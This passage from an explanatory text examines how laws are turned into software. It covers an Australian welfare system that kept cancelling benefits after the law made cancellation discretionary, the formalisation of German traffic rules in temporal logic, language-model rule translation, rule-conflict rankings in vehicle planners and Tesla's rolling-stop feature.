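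The Australian Capital Territory publishes its vote-counting program, which has helped outsiders find mistakes. Researchers at the Australian National University found one days before a live election count. They also reported a flaw in the law itself. To break a tie among three or more of the weakest candidates, the legislation required officials to go back to a round in which all the tied candidates had different totals. In the worst case, this could take them back to the start, where every candidate had zero. The electoral authority already knew about the problem, and its software instead looked for a round in which one tied candidate had fewer votes than the others. This is a sensible repair, but officials made it without changing the Act, and it can exclude a different candidate from the one the literal rule would exclude.

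French housing benefits may involve similar choices. However, Monat and colleagues found the date ambiguities in Catala code and did not examine claimants' payments, so there is no evidence that anyone received the wrong amount.

### When "must" became "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework also cancelled benefits without the judgement the law required. Under section 42AF(2) of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act, a person who persistently missed required tasks without a reasonable excuse could eventually lose their benefit. Until April 2022, the section required an official who found no excuse to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official had to decide whether to impose it.

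```
Before April 2022
    persistent failure and no reasonable excuse
        => cancel the benefit

From April 2022
    persistent failure and no reasonable excuse
        => decide whether to cancel the benefit
```

The new word gave officials discretion. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, they could decline to impose a penalty that would have no practical effect or was otherwise inappropriate. An example is someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

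Nobody changed the software, so the system still cancelled the benefit as soon as an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the officials did not consider the new question either. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* counts 985 cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. After each cancellation, the person went four weeks without income support and had to reapply.

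The mistake began while officials were drafting the amendment. DEWR's policy staff intended the wording to reflect existing practice, so they planned no changes to the system. They assumed the department's lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment's legal effect. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". After a meeting, DEWR replied that the bill would not change existing processes, and the Ombudsman found no record of further objections.

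Routine checks missed the error because both agencies believed the automation followed the law. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not stop the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman considered the delay unacceptable and said DEWR had left job seekers to bear the risk.

Australian courts have not clearly settled whether a human must exercise every discretion, according to guidance that the Ombudsman quotes. But that uncertainty does not justify this system, which did not weigh the affected person's circumstances at all.

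Working out who deserved repayment was also difficult. Correcting an averaged debt requires the right income figures, but no calculation can show what an official would have decided about an appointment missed two years earlier. DEWR reviewed old files and repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information. It asked others for more evidence, such as details of an illness, unstable housing or family violence.

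By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) judged the process unfair because people had to go to great lengths to find old information after the agency made an error. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose cancellations were identified as unlawful, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service over a similar period.

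The government has promised to put human decision-makers back into the process where the law requires discretion. In August 2026, DEWR's secretary, Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations under section 42AF(2) would remain paused until this was done, probably until early 2027.

### How officials compare

A defender of automation could reply that officials also make mistakes and treat similar cases differently. The compliance framework provides some evidence for this. Staff at outside employment services decide whether people had a valid reason for missing a task, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that reviewers overturned a high proportion of their decisions. Services Australia also concluded that many people had never been able to meet the requirements in their job plans.

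An overturned decision isn't always an error, since the reviewer may have had more information. Still, this finding and the officials' failure to notice the word "may" are both reasons not to assume that adding a person makes a system reliable. None of these inquiries compared people and software on the same cases, so they cannot show which makes more mistakes.

The clearer difference is that a program repeats its error in every case it handles, whereas an official who misreads a rule affects one caseload, and a colleague may read it correctly. This repetition can make the victims easier to find than if hundreds of officials had made separate mistakes. DEWR, for example, identified all 985 cancellations once it understood the fault.

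Automation made it practical to average the incomes of hundreds of thousands of people, a method officials had previously used sparingly. Officials could have produced Robodebt's false debts by hand if the government had ordered them to average everyone's income, but that would have taken far more work, and some staff might have refused or asked for payslips.

People counting by hand could also have misread "last transfer", but candidates' observers could watch a paper count and object during it. To check the electronic count, outsiders had to rebuild the program from its specification and run it on the votes, which they could do only because the commission had published them.

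## How are traffic rules turned into conditions an automated vehicle can compute?

Engineers translate traffic law into predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions that software computes from data, such as "the car is in the intersection". They have to define even vague terms precisely, because an automated vehicle following a truck at 100 km/h can't wait for an official to decide whether the gap ahead is "sufficient", as an office applying a statute could. The vehicle's planner, which chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds, can then discard any path that breaks a rule. A separate monitor can apply the same conditions to a recording after a crash to check whether the vehicle obeyed the law.

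Researchers in Munich developed much of the method between 2017 and 2022, working mostly with the German road traffic regulation (StVO). *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) sets it out in four steps.

1. Collect the statute, the court decisions that interpret it, legal commentaries and lawyers' advice.
2. Restate the rule precisely in ordinary language, including when it applies. A lawyer can check this version without reading any logic.
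3. Define the predicates the rule needs, and replace vague words with measurable thresholds.
4. Combine the predicates into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

They then ran the formulas on recordings of real traffic. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues had already found, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, that writing a rule in logic was easier than making its terms precise. One line of logic can state that an overtaking driver must keep a safe distance, but a vehicle cannot apply it until somebody decides how many metres are safe.

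### How many metres are safe?

Section 4(1) of the StVO tells drivers to keep "a sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, so that they can "pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops" (translated in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020). Researchers in robot law in Rizaldi's group found no fixed number of metres in the German sources. A distance is sufficient if the following vehicle could stop behind the one in front after an unexpected emergency brake, given the speed, the road surface and the driver's reaction time.

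This reading leads to a calculation. Suppose both cars travel at speed $v$ and the front car suddenly brakes at a rate $b$. The driver behind takes a time $t$ to react and then brakes at a rate $a$. A car that brakes steadily from speed $v$ at rate $a$ travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops, so the rear car needs $vt + v^2/2a$ in total, while the front car moves forward by $v^2/2b$. The gap must cover the difference:

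$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, the answer depends heavily on the other three numbers.

| Assumptions | Reaction time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal brakes, with the values in Rizaldi and colleagues' example | 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| Weaker brakes on the rear car | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48.75 m |
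| Values in Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway study | 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 11.1 m |

The statute specifies none of these parameters. A vehicle that keeps a distance of 12 metres obeys the law under the values in the bottom row but breaks it under the others. An engineer had to choose the reaction time of 0.3 seconds, perhaps with good reason, since it suits a computer better than a person.

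German drivers also learn, as a rule of thumb, to keep a following distance in metres of half their speedometer reading, which would require 54 metres here. The October 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll) attributes this rule to Maierhofer's motorway study, but that study uses the braking formula.

When the cars travel at different speeds, each term uses the speed of the car it describes. With the values in the bottom row, a car doing 35 m/s behind one doing 30 m/s needs a gap of about 29 metres, more than twice the distance needed at equal speeds.

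The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, which is not always enough to rule out a collision. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² after a one-second reaction time, and the front car can brake at only 6 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 11.25 metres. During the reaction time, the front car slows to 24 m/s and the gap shrinks by 3 metres. The rear car then brakes harder but remains faster for another three seconds, closing 9 more metres. If the starting gap is less than 12 metres, the cars collide while both are still moving, even if the gap exceeds the formula's minimum.

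Rizaldi and colleagues covered this case with a separate formula. While writing their proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant, they found that they also had to consider whether the front car stops before the driver behind reacts. Their checker approves a gap exactly when the cars cannot collide, given the assumed reaction time and braking rates. Maierhofer and colleagues avoided the extra case by assuming that a vehicle in front can always brake harder than the one behind. Neither approach protects a vehicle on ice if its software still assumes that it can brake at 8 m/s².

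### One rule in temporal logic

The full safe-distance rule in the motorway study has an exception for a driver who loses the gap because somebody else cuts in. With shortened names, it reads

$$G\big((\text{same\_lane} \land \text{in\_front} \land \neg O_{[0,3]}(\text{cut\_in} \land P\,\neg\text{cut\_in})) \Rightarrow \text{safe\_distance}\big).$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $G$ | At every moment until the recording ends |
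| $\land$ | And |
| $\neg$ | Not |
| $O_{[0,3]}$ | At least once in the last three seconds |
| $P$ | At the moment just before |
| $\Rightarrow$ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |

The expression inside the inner brackets is true at the instant a cut-in begins, when the other car is cutting in but was not a moment earlier. The whole formula means that the vehicle must keep a safe distance from any car ahead in its lane, unless that car started cutting in during the last three seconds. If a car starts to cut in at second 10 of a recording, the vehicle behind has until second 13 to restore the gap. An allowance like this is sensible because one driver could otherwise put another in breach of the law by cutting in, but the researchers chose the three-second figure themselves.

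Each predicate has its own definition. The other car is "in front" if its rear bumper is further along the road than the vehicle's front bumper. The two are in the same lane if their outlines overlap the same lane on a digital map. The other car is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including the vehicle's own, and points towards the vehicle's lane.

The seconds in the formula require metric temporal logic. Rizaldi's and Esterle's groups used linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last. This caused trouble with section 5(4) of the StVO, under which an overtaking driver must move back to the right "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues encoded the duty as

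$$G(\text{merging} \leftrightarrow \text{safe\_to\_return}),$$

where the double arrow means that both sides must be true at the same moments. They tested it on a single simulated overtaking, with a path from an automated vehicle's control software. The car obeyed their other two overtaking rules but broke this one, because it did not start to merge at the very instant when merging became safe.

Replacing the double arrow with $\Rightarrow$ solves that problem, and the simulated car then complies. But the weaker formula only forbids returning too early, so a car that stays in the left lane for an hour also complies. Esterle and colleagues nevertheless adopted this reading for their own rules. A logic with a clock could instead require the driver to return within a fixed time, such as five seconds, but someone would have to justify the chosen limit.

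Signal temporal logic, another variant, can measure how well a vehicle complies with a limit, but it doesn't help anyone choose the limit. If the rule requires a distance of 30 metres and the vehicle keeps 26, the result is −4 instead of just "no". According to Manas and colleagues' survey, this helps with duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, because it shows how close a vehicle is to the limit.

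### Exceptions, definitions and thresholds

Esterle and colleagues worked on dual carriageways and began each rule with a premise, a list of exceptions and a conclusion. Drivers in Germany must not pass on the right, for example, but the StVO has exceptions for lanes that branch off, for acceleration lanes, for dense traffic and for built-up areas, although the last of these does not cover motorways. Adding the opposite of each exception to the premise gives a ban that applies when

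$$\neg\text{branching\_lane} \land \neg\text{acceleration\_lane} \land \neg\text{dense} \land (\neg\text{built\_up} \lor \text{motorway}),$$

where $\lor$ means "or". Without the brackets, the usual order of "and" before "or" would extend the ban to every part of a motorway, even in the dense traffic that the law exempts.

The StVO doesn't define overtaking either. Rizaldi and colleagues took it to mean changing lanes, passing a vehicle and returning. Esterle and colleagues found a 1968 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice under which passing is enough. A driver who stays in the right-hand lane and passes a slower car in the left lane has overtaken illegally under the court's definition, but has not overtaken at all under Rizaldi and colleagues' definition. Anyone who encoded the statute without reading the court decisions would probably have missed the court's definition.

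*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extends the method to intersections. It gives each traffic sign a priority number for each direction of travel, so that a vehicle with a 5 goes before a vehicle with a 2. At a yellow light, a vehicle must stop if it can do so before the intersection without braking harder than 4 m/s². Braking that hard from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres. To keep the problem manageable, the paper leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and assumes that the vehicle has a clear view of the intersection.

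Courts had supplied few of the numbers that these projects needed.

| Concept in the law | Condition in the code | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | At least 10 km/h faster | A court decision about trucks, which Esterle and colleagues applied to cars |
| Dense traffic | Eight or more vehicles within 20 m | Esterle and colleagues |
| Driving so slowly as to impede traffic | At least 54 km/h below the highest permitted or recommended speed | Maierhofer and colleagues, motorway study |
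| Congestion | Three or more vehicles ahead in the lane, at 10 km/h or less | Motorway study |
| Endangering another vehicle at an intersection | Making it brake at 1 m/s² or more, or crossing its path less than 1 s before it arrives or 0.5 s after it leaves | Maierhofer and colleagues, intersection study |

Both of Maierhofer's studies list their values as user-defined parameters, so a court or regulator that disagreed with a value could change it without rewriting the formula. But changing a value can have large effects. The motorway study assumes a recommended speed of 132 km/h where there is no speed limit, so a car with no slow vehicle ahead impedes traffic at 78 km/h but not at 79.

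### What recorded driving shows

Human drivers break many of these rules. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly from highD, a dataset of vehicle paths that drones recorded from above German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
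| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| All the rules tested | 36.56% |

The safe-distance result is striking because the short assumed reaction time made the required gap smaller. However, $G$ requires that gap at every moment, so one brief lapse was enough for a vehicle to fail. The failures on the separate rules add up to about 65% of vehicles, and 63% failed at least one rule, so hardly any vehicle can have broken two. Tailgating and speeding mostly involved different drivers, at least during these few seconds.

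Every vehicle complied with the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but only because the recordings contained no such situations. A formula of the form "if there is congestion, then …" is true whenever there is no congestion. The same problem affects the intersection study, which used drone recordings of two German intersections. Almost all vehicles gave way when they had to, and about 90% met the stop-sign rule. But most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, so compliance among those that did must have been lower than 90%. The study also reports that 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule. Those vehicles were simulated, and most of them stopped slightly too late, so the figure does not measure how human drivers behave.

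Esterle and colleagues measured violations in INTERACTION, a public collection of traffic recordings. Drivers at a German merging point kept less than the safe distance about 8% of the time, compared with about 4% at a Chinese one. In both places, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. These lane-change violations made up almost none of the total recording time, because the researchers defined a lane change as lasting only an instant. The formulas encode German rules, so the Chinese figures don't measure lawbreaking in China.

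These tests help engineers find mistakes. Esterle and colleagues corrected several predicates after running them on the recordings, and they suggest that a violation rate near 100% probably indicates a faulty formula. A rate of 37% is harder to interpret, because it may mean that many drivers follow too closely or that the threshold is stricter than the one a court would apply. Esterle and colleagues found many more safe-distance violations than an earlier study did, and they attribute the difference to including a one-second reaction time, which the earlier study left out.

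Some researchers would take the thresholds from human driving. Manas and colleagues' survey describes a project that used hundreds of recorded lane changes to decide how far a vehicle may drift sideways before it interferes with others. Another project allows speeds 5% above the limit, to match the way police enforce it. The survey compares the lane-change project's method to the way courts judge what is reasonable. That comparison is fair where most people drive well, but given the motorway figures above, a threshold based on normal behaviour could make tailgating lawful. The 5% tolerance treats speeds that police choose not to penalise as speeds the vehicle has a right to drive.

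### How much of the law is covered

The Munich projects each encoded a few rules for one kind of road. Manas and colleagues found in 2025 that most research still dealt with subsets of traffic rules, such as those for motorway driving or basic traffic signals. They called it "daunting" to encode even one country's full traffic code and keep it up to date. The US Federal Highway Administration started work on a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles in 2021.

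In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (December 2025), Sartor and Wyner write that engineers can encode either a narrow set of rules that they can verify mathematically or a broad set with more exceptions and vague terms. Sartor and Wyner chose the broad strategy for parts of the United Kingdom's Highway Code, which they wrote in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software converts into Prolog. The vehicle's other software proposes an action, such as entering a junction, and the Prolog rules determine whether it is permissible.

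The Highway Code is harder to encode because only some of its rules are legal obligations. A driver must stop at a red light, but many other rules use the word "should" and are not binding on their own. Courts may still consider these rules when deciding who was liable for an accident. An encoding that treated every "should" as binding would be stricter than the law, but leaving these rules out would omit guidance that a judge might rely on.

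Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues write in *No More Traffic Tickets* that compliance "can be fully controlled" unless other road users break the rules. This is a reasonable engineering goal for the encoded rules if everyone accepts the thresholds and the sensors are accurate. It doesn't extend to provisions that nobody has encoded, and conflicts between two rules need separate treatment.

### Translation by language models

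Writing formulas by hand requires people who understand both law and logic, so researchers have tried using language models instead. For *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) collected 50 traffic rules, mainly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and wrote a formula in metric temporal logic for each. They gave several models a template for valid formulas, a list of predicates and two worked examples, each of which broke a rule into parts, translated the parts and joined the results. Each model translated every rule five times, and the researchers kept the most common answer.

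GPT-4 translated 72.91% of the rules correctly with these step-by-step examples and 43.75% when the examples gave only the finished formulas. All the formulas it produced with the step-by-step examples were grammatical. Most errors were wrong connectives, such as "and" for "or", and wrong predicates were the next most common. For example, one rule requires drivers to give way to certain pedestrians and cyclists "at roundabouts and crossroads". A literal "and" would limit the duty to places that are both a roundabout and a crossroads, and no such place exists. Only the GPT models correctly used "or" for this rule.

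The researchers removed some of the vagueness before the models translated the rules. The StVO requires drivers to travel only at a speed that lets them keep constant control of the vehicle. The dataset replaces this with staying below the maximum speed limit, but a driver can lose control on a wet bend well below the limit. The accuracy figure therefore measures how well the models translated rules after a person had made some of the hardest interpretive choices.

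*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules' vague wording. Its September 2026 test used 20 rules that German courts had drawn from a single road marking, the solid white line. One detailed prompt had a language model work in four stages: identify who does what under which conditions, describe the scene with any unstated facts, write the rule in Prolog, and present the result with an explanation. For a ban on overtaking across the line, the model produced Prolog code that amounts to this:

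```
overtaking is prohibited if
    the driver and the vehicle ahead share a lane, and
    the next lane carries oncoming traffic, and
    a solid white line runs between these lanes, and
    the driver would overtake by entering the oncoming lane
```

The last line confines the ban to drivers who use the oncoming lane, so a driver with enough room may still overtake without touching the line. This is correct, as another rule in the set confirms. But one of the unstated facts the model supplied was that a road with a solid white line has at least two lanes, one for each direction. This assumption did no harm here, but it could cause errors if a programmer reused it as a general fact, because several other rules in the set concern solid lines that mark the edge of the road.

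The four-stage prompt got 15 of the 20 rules right. A simpler prompt with 19 worked examples got 12 right when the rules were written in ordinary English and 11 when they were written in a restricted English similar to Sartor and Wyner's. A lead of three rules is small, and the four-stage prompt failed on two rules that the restricted English version got right. All three methods used GPT-4.1, which was far behind the best models by September 2026, so newer models might do better.

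One rule forbids a driver to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. No method connected the narrow lane to the ban. The model also tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, partly because Prolog has no built-in way to express time. The model did not consistently establish which rule prevails when two conflict. When a rule required a safe distance, it often wrote a predicate called `safe_distance` without giving a number, so engineers would still have to define the distance, which is the problem Rizaldi and colleagues had started with.

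In the largest of these tests, a model had to identify which rules apply in a given situation. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions it covers, such as a T-intersection or a work zone. Without special training, the model, Qwen3-8B, found nearly all the right labels but added so many wrong ones that only about a fifth of its choices were correct. For instance, it often labelled provisions that mentioned traffic lights as applying to intersections. Training the model separately on each label raised the share of correct choices to about three-quarters.

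Jian and colleagues then had the model list what a vehicle must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features and traffic. It scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternatives. These scores measure how much the model's wording overlaps with a hand-written answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.733 doesn't mean that the model got 73% of the duties right. An answer that left out a "not" would reverse the rule but score only slightly lower.

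The group also built a monitor from these requirements and used it at a national competition in China, where 20 automated driving systems from research institutions drove on real roads among virtual vehicles and pedestrians. Experts confirmed the violations it reported. 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the rates would be lower in ordinary driving. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems treat other road users only as obstacles to avoid and don't track who has priority.

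## When may an automated vehicle break a traffic rule?

Traffic rules sometimes conflict, and the law seldom fully specifies which one takes priority. For example, a driver stopped at a red light with an ambulance behind must stay behind the stop line but also make room. A planner that discards every path that breaks a rule may then have no paths left, so engineers have to decide beforehand which rules a vehicle may break and when. They also have to decide how closely it should copy human drivers, many of whom speed a little or roll through stop signs.

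### Four ways to program the same rule

Suppose a van has broken down on a two-way street with a solid line that drivers must not cross. An automated car behind it can pass only by crossing the line into the oncoming lane. The car's engineers could encode the rule against crossing as a hard limit, a penalty, a rule with an exception, or one rule in a ranked list.

| Method | Example | What the car does |
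|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Never cross the line | Waits until the van moves |
| Weighted penalty | Crossing costs 30 points and each second of delay costs 1 | Crosses if it expects to wait more than 30 seconds |
| Exception | Do not cross, except to pass a stationary vehicle when the other lane is clear | Passes when the other lane is clear |
| Ranked list, line above progress | Avoid collisions, then respect the line, then make progress | Waits until the van moves |
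| Ranked list, progress above line | Avoid collisions, then make progress, then respect the line | Passes when the other lane is clear |

Hard limits are the easiest to check. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that looks up the local rules and removes overtaking from the vehicle's options when it detects a no-passing zone. As long as it detects the zone correctly, the vehicle can be relied on not to cross the line. But the method has no exception for the van and doesn't specify what to do when two hard limits conflict.

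With penalties, the planner adds up the points for each possible path and chooses the path with the lowest total. This allows compromises, but it also means that enough small penalties can outweigh a large one. If a collision adds 1,000 points and each second of delay adds one, a 17-minute delay is worse than a collision, and a 1% chance of a collision adds only 10 points to a path. An engineer can raise the collision penalty, but then has to check how it interacts with all the other penalties. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) write that suitable weights for the penalties depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misinterpret.

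If the law contains an exception, a vehicle that uses it has not broken the law at all. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, encoded the ambulance case using German law and the Vienna Convention. With shortened names, their rule is

$$G\big((\text{at\_intersection} \land \text{red}) \Rightarrow (\text{stop\_before\_line} \lor (\text{priority\_vehicle\_behind} \land \text{cross\_line}))\big).$$

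The "or" ($\lor$) lets a car cross the stop line on red if an ambulance or other priority vehicle is behind it. But a car that stays still also satisfies the formula, so a separate rule must make it move aside, and another must keep it from driving into cross traffic. Engineers would also need to foresee every combination of rules that might conflict, which Halder and colleagues consider often intractable.

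### What changes when the ranking changes

With a ranked list, engineers do not have to foresee each combination. The planner compares two paths on the most important rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. This is called lexicographic order. In the system Halder and colleagues describe, the vehicle first looks for a path that obeys every rule and uses the ranking only when it finds none.

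In their main example, which is close to the case of the van, a vehicle has broken down and the car behind must leave its lane to pass. Each possible path gets a level from 0 to 1 for collisions, 0 to 6 for lack of progress and 0 to 3 for leaving the lane, where 0 means no violation. The lane level depends on how far the car leaves its lane and for how long, so it is lower if the car returns after passing.

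To compare paths quickly, the planner combines the levels into a single score. If $c$, $p$ and $l$ are the levels for collisions, progress and the lane, the score is

$$s = 32c + 4p + l.$$

The vehicle chooses the option with the lowest score. The multipliers keep the ranks separate because the worst levels for progress and the lane add up to 27, less than the 32 points for a collision. Ranking the lane above progress changes the formula to $32c + 8l + p$.

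| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Score with progress above lane | Score with lane above progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | **5** | 9 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| Pass, go furthest and do not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| Stay in the lane, making little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | **5** |
| Stay in the lane and hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 | 36 |

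The road, the car and the five paths are the same in both cases, but the car passes under one ranking and waits under the other. Whoever sets the ranking decides whether holding up traffic is worse than leaving the lane, a legal choice that better sensors would not settle.

Halder and colleagues rank progress above staying in the lane in their example, but the list of 12 rules in the same paper's traffic simulations ranks staying in the lane above keeping traffic moving and arriving on schedule. A car following that list would wait behind the van. They do not derive either order from a statute, which is reasonable for testing an algorithm but would not be enough for a car on a public road.

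Strict ranking can also produce crude behaviour. If progress ranks above staying within the line, a car might cross it to save a few seconds, even if the van's driver is about to pull away. The opposite ranking would keep the car waiting for as long as the van stayed there. An engineer could compromise by counting only waits of more than a minute as a lack of progress, but would then have to justify choosing one minute as the threshold.

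Setting the levels involves similar choices. Without levels, the planner would choose a path that violates an important rule by 3.005 over one that violates it by 3.006, however badly the first path broke every lower-ranked rule. Grouping violations into levels prevents this. Halder and colleagues suggest, for instance, that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h might count as practically equivalent, while 10 km/h is much more serious. But the outcome can depend on where an engineer draws the boundaries. In their example, the planner chooses the path that goes furthest if it compares exact distances, but chooses one that stays closer to the lane if both fall within the same level of progress.

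The planner took 0.38 seconds on average to choose a path across 1,750 simulated scenarios, compared with 4.9 seconds for a method that handles the rules one at a time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 5 metres in 0.38 seconds. The researchers have not yet tested the planner on real roads.

They also recommend that a safety operator or an automated checker approve any deliberate violation before the vehicle carries it out. Without approval, the vehicle would make a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. Approval would help in the case of the van, because software could mistake a van in a queue for one that has broken down, and the vehicle would then use the oncoming lane to pass waiting traffic.

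Lawmakers may not want to rank every pair of rules. According to Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, authorities usually specify only a partial order. In their case study of ships, the international collision regulations require a vessel to hold its course and speed while another overtakes it, but to turn to starboard to give way to certain crossing vessels. The regulations do not specify which duty to break when both apply.

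Lercher and colleagues let regulators leave such pairs of rules unranked and manufacturers fill in the gaps. They proved that a manufacturer's additions can rule out some lawful behaviour but cannot make unlawful behaviour lawful. If a regulator ranked avoiding collisions above the other two rules but left those two unranked, a car behind the van could lawfully wait or pass, and cars of different makes might behave differently. The regulator would not have to settle every conflict, but other drivers could find the cars harder to predict.

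### Pavements, speed limits and pedestrians

A traffic code only partly describes how people drive. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, began asking how closely automated vehicles should follow human practice. They asked whether engineers should ever program a vehicle to mount the pavement (sidewalk), exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians.

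British law is inconsistent about driving on pavements. The Road Traffic Act 1988 forbids it but makes an exception for saving life, putting out a fire or dealing with a similar emergency. In England and Wales, the Highway Act 1835 contains a similar offence with no such exception. A driver who swerves onto an empty pavement to avoid a child therefore breaks the 1835 Act, though a prosecution seems unlikely.

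Police guidelines recommended a fixed penalty for speeding only when a driver exceeded the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph on a 70 mph motorway. The Commissions noted that a human driver with right of way might sometimes edge forward through people crossing in front, but should not do so if they were standing around someone lying injured in the road, a difference that software might not be able to detect.

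The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart counted the responses as follows.

| Should a vehicle ever be able to do this? | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 70 in favour |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 64 in favour |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving | 124 | 46 in favour |
| Exceed the speed limit within the police tolerance | 123 | About half in favour in limited cases, about 60 against |
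| Edge through pedestrians | 125 | About 30 in favour, mostly with limits, and about 60 strongly against |

Support for mounting the pavement was lower when the reason was convenience instead of safety. These figures do not measure public opinion, because the respondents volunteered and many were companies, insurers or campaign groups.

Most supporters of letting automated vehicles mount the pavement thought the vehicles should have the same options as a human driver. Opponents replied that the sensors might not detect someone stepping out of a building, and that hitting the kerb could burst a tyre. Transport Systems Catapult, a technology centre, expected that swerving would very rarely be the best response on roads with a 30 mph limit. The Commissions also asked whether a vehicle could simply brake when someone ran into the road, to avoid endangering people on the pavement. But under a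 United Nations resolution, automated vehicles should try to tolerate other people's mistakes, which may require more than obeying the rules and braking.

Ordinary motorists were more willing to allow speeding. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 of them on whether an automated vehicle should be able to exceed the limit within the police tolerance. 85% agreed if it was in the interests of safety, 75% if it avoided sharp braking at the start of a lower limit, and 68% if it helped traffic flow.

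The Crown Prosecution Service objected that the tolerance for speeding concerns only enforcement and does not permit anyone to exceed the limit. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety explained that the police allow a margin because their equipment is not perfectly accurate and they want to concentrate on serious offences. Neither reason applies to a computer choosing its speed. Transport Systems Catapult also warned that manufacturers would compete to offer faster journeys, so the top of the tolerance would become the new limit. These objections are persuasive because a manufacturer that programs every car to drive above the limit turns enforcement discretion into a general exception that no legislature approved.

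The Commissions' analysis settled none of the three questions. It concluded that a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation was impossible, and suggested that developers and regulators discuss unclear rules and explain to the public how vehicles would handle conflicts. It pointed to Singapore, which had set up such a working group, as a possible model. Singapore's 2019 technical guidance put safety first and traffic flow second, and one of its examples was crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car. The guidance therefore gives a public answer in the case of the van, which a manufacturer would otherwise have to decide itself.

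In their 2022 final report, before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended a forum that could propose changes to road rules but not make them. They also recommended that a regulator investigate violations by automated vehicles. A company whose vehicle stopped in a box junction would not automatically receive the £130 fine that a human driver would. The regulator would first find out how and why it happened, then choose a sanction, from a warning to withdrawal of the vehicle's authorisation.

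### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla copied a common human violation without waiting for a change in the law. In October 2020 it gave a limited group of customers an update to Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that, despite its name, does not make a car driverless. The update added a "rolling stop" function for intersections where every approach has a stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, lists seven conditions for using it. In shortened form, they are:

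```
the car may roll through if
    the function is enabled in the settings, and
    the intersection is an all-way stop, and
    the car is travelling below 5.6 mph, and
    it detects no relevant moving cars nearby, and
    it detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and
    visibility is sufficient, and
    every road entering has a limit of 30 mph or less
```

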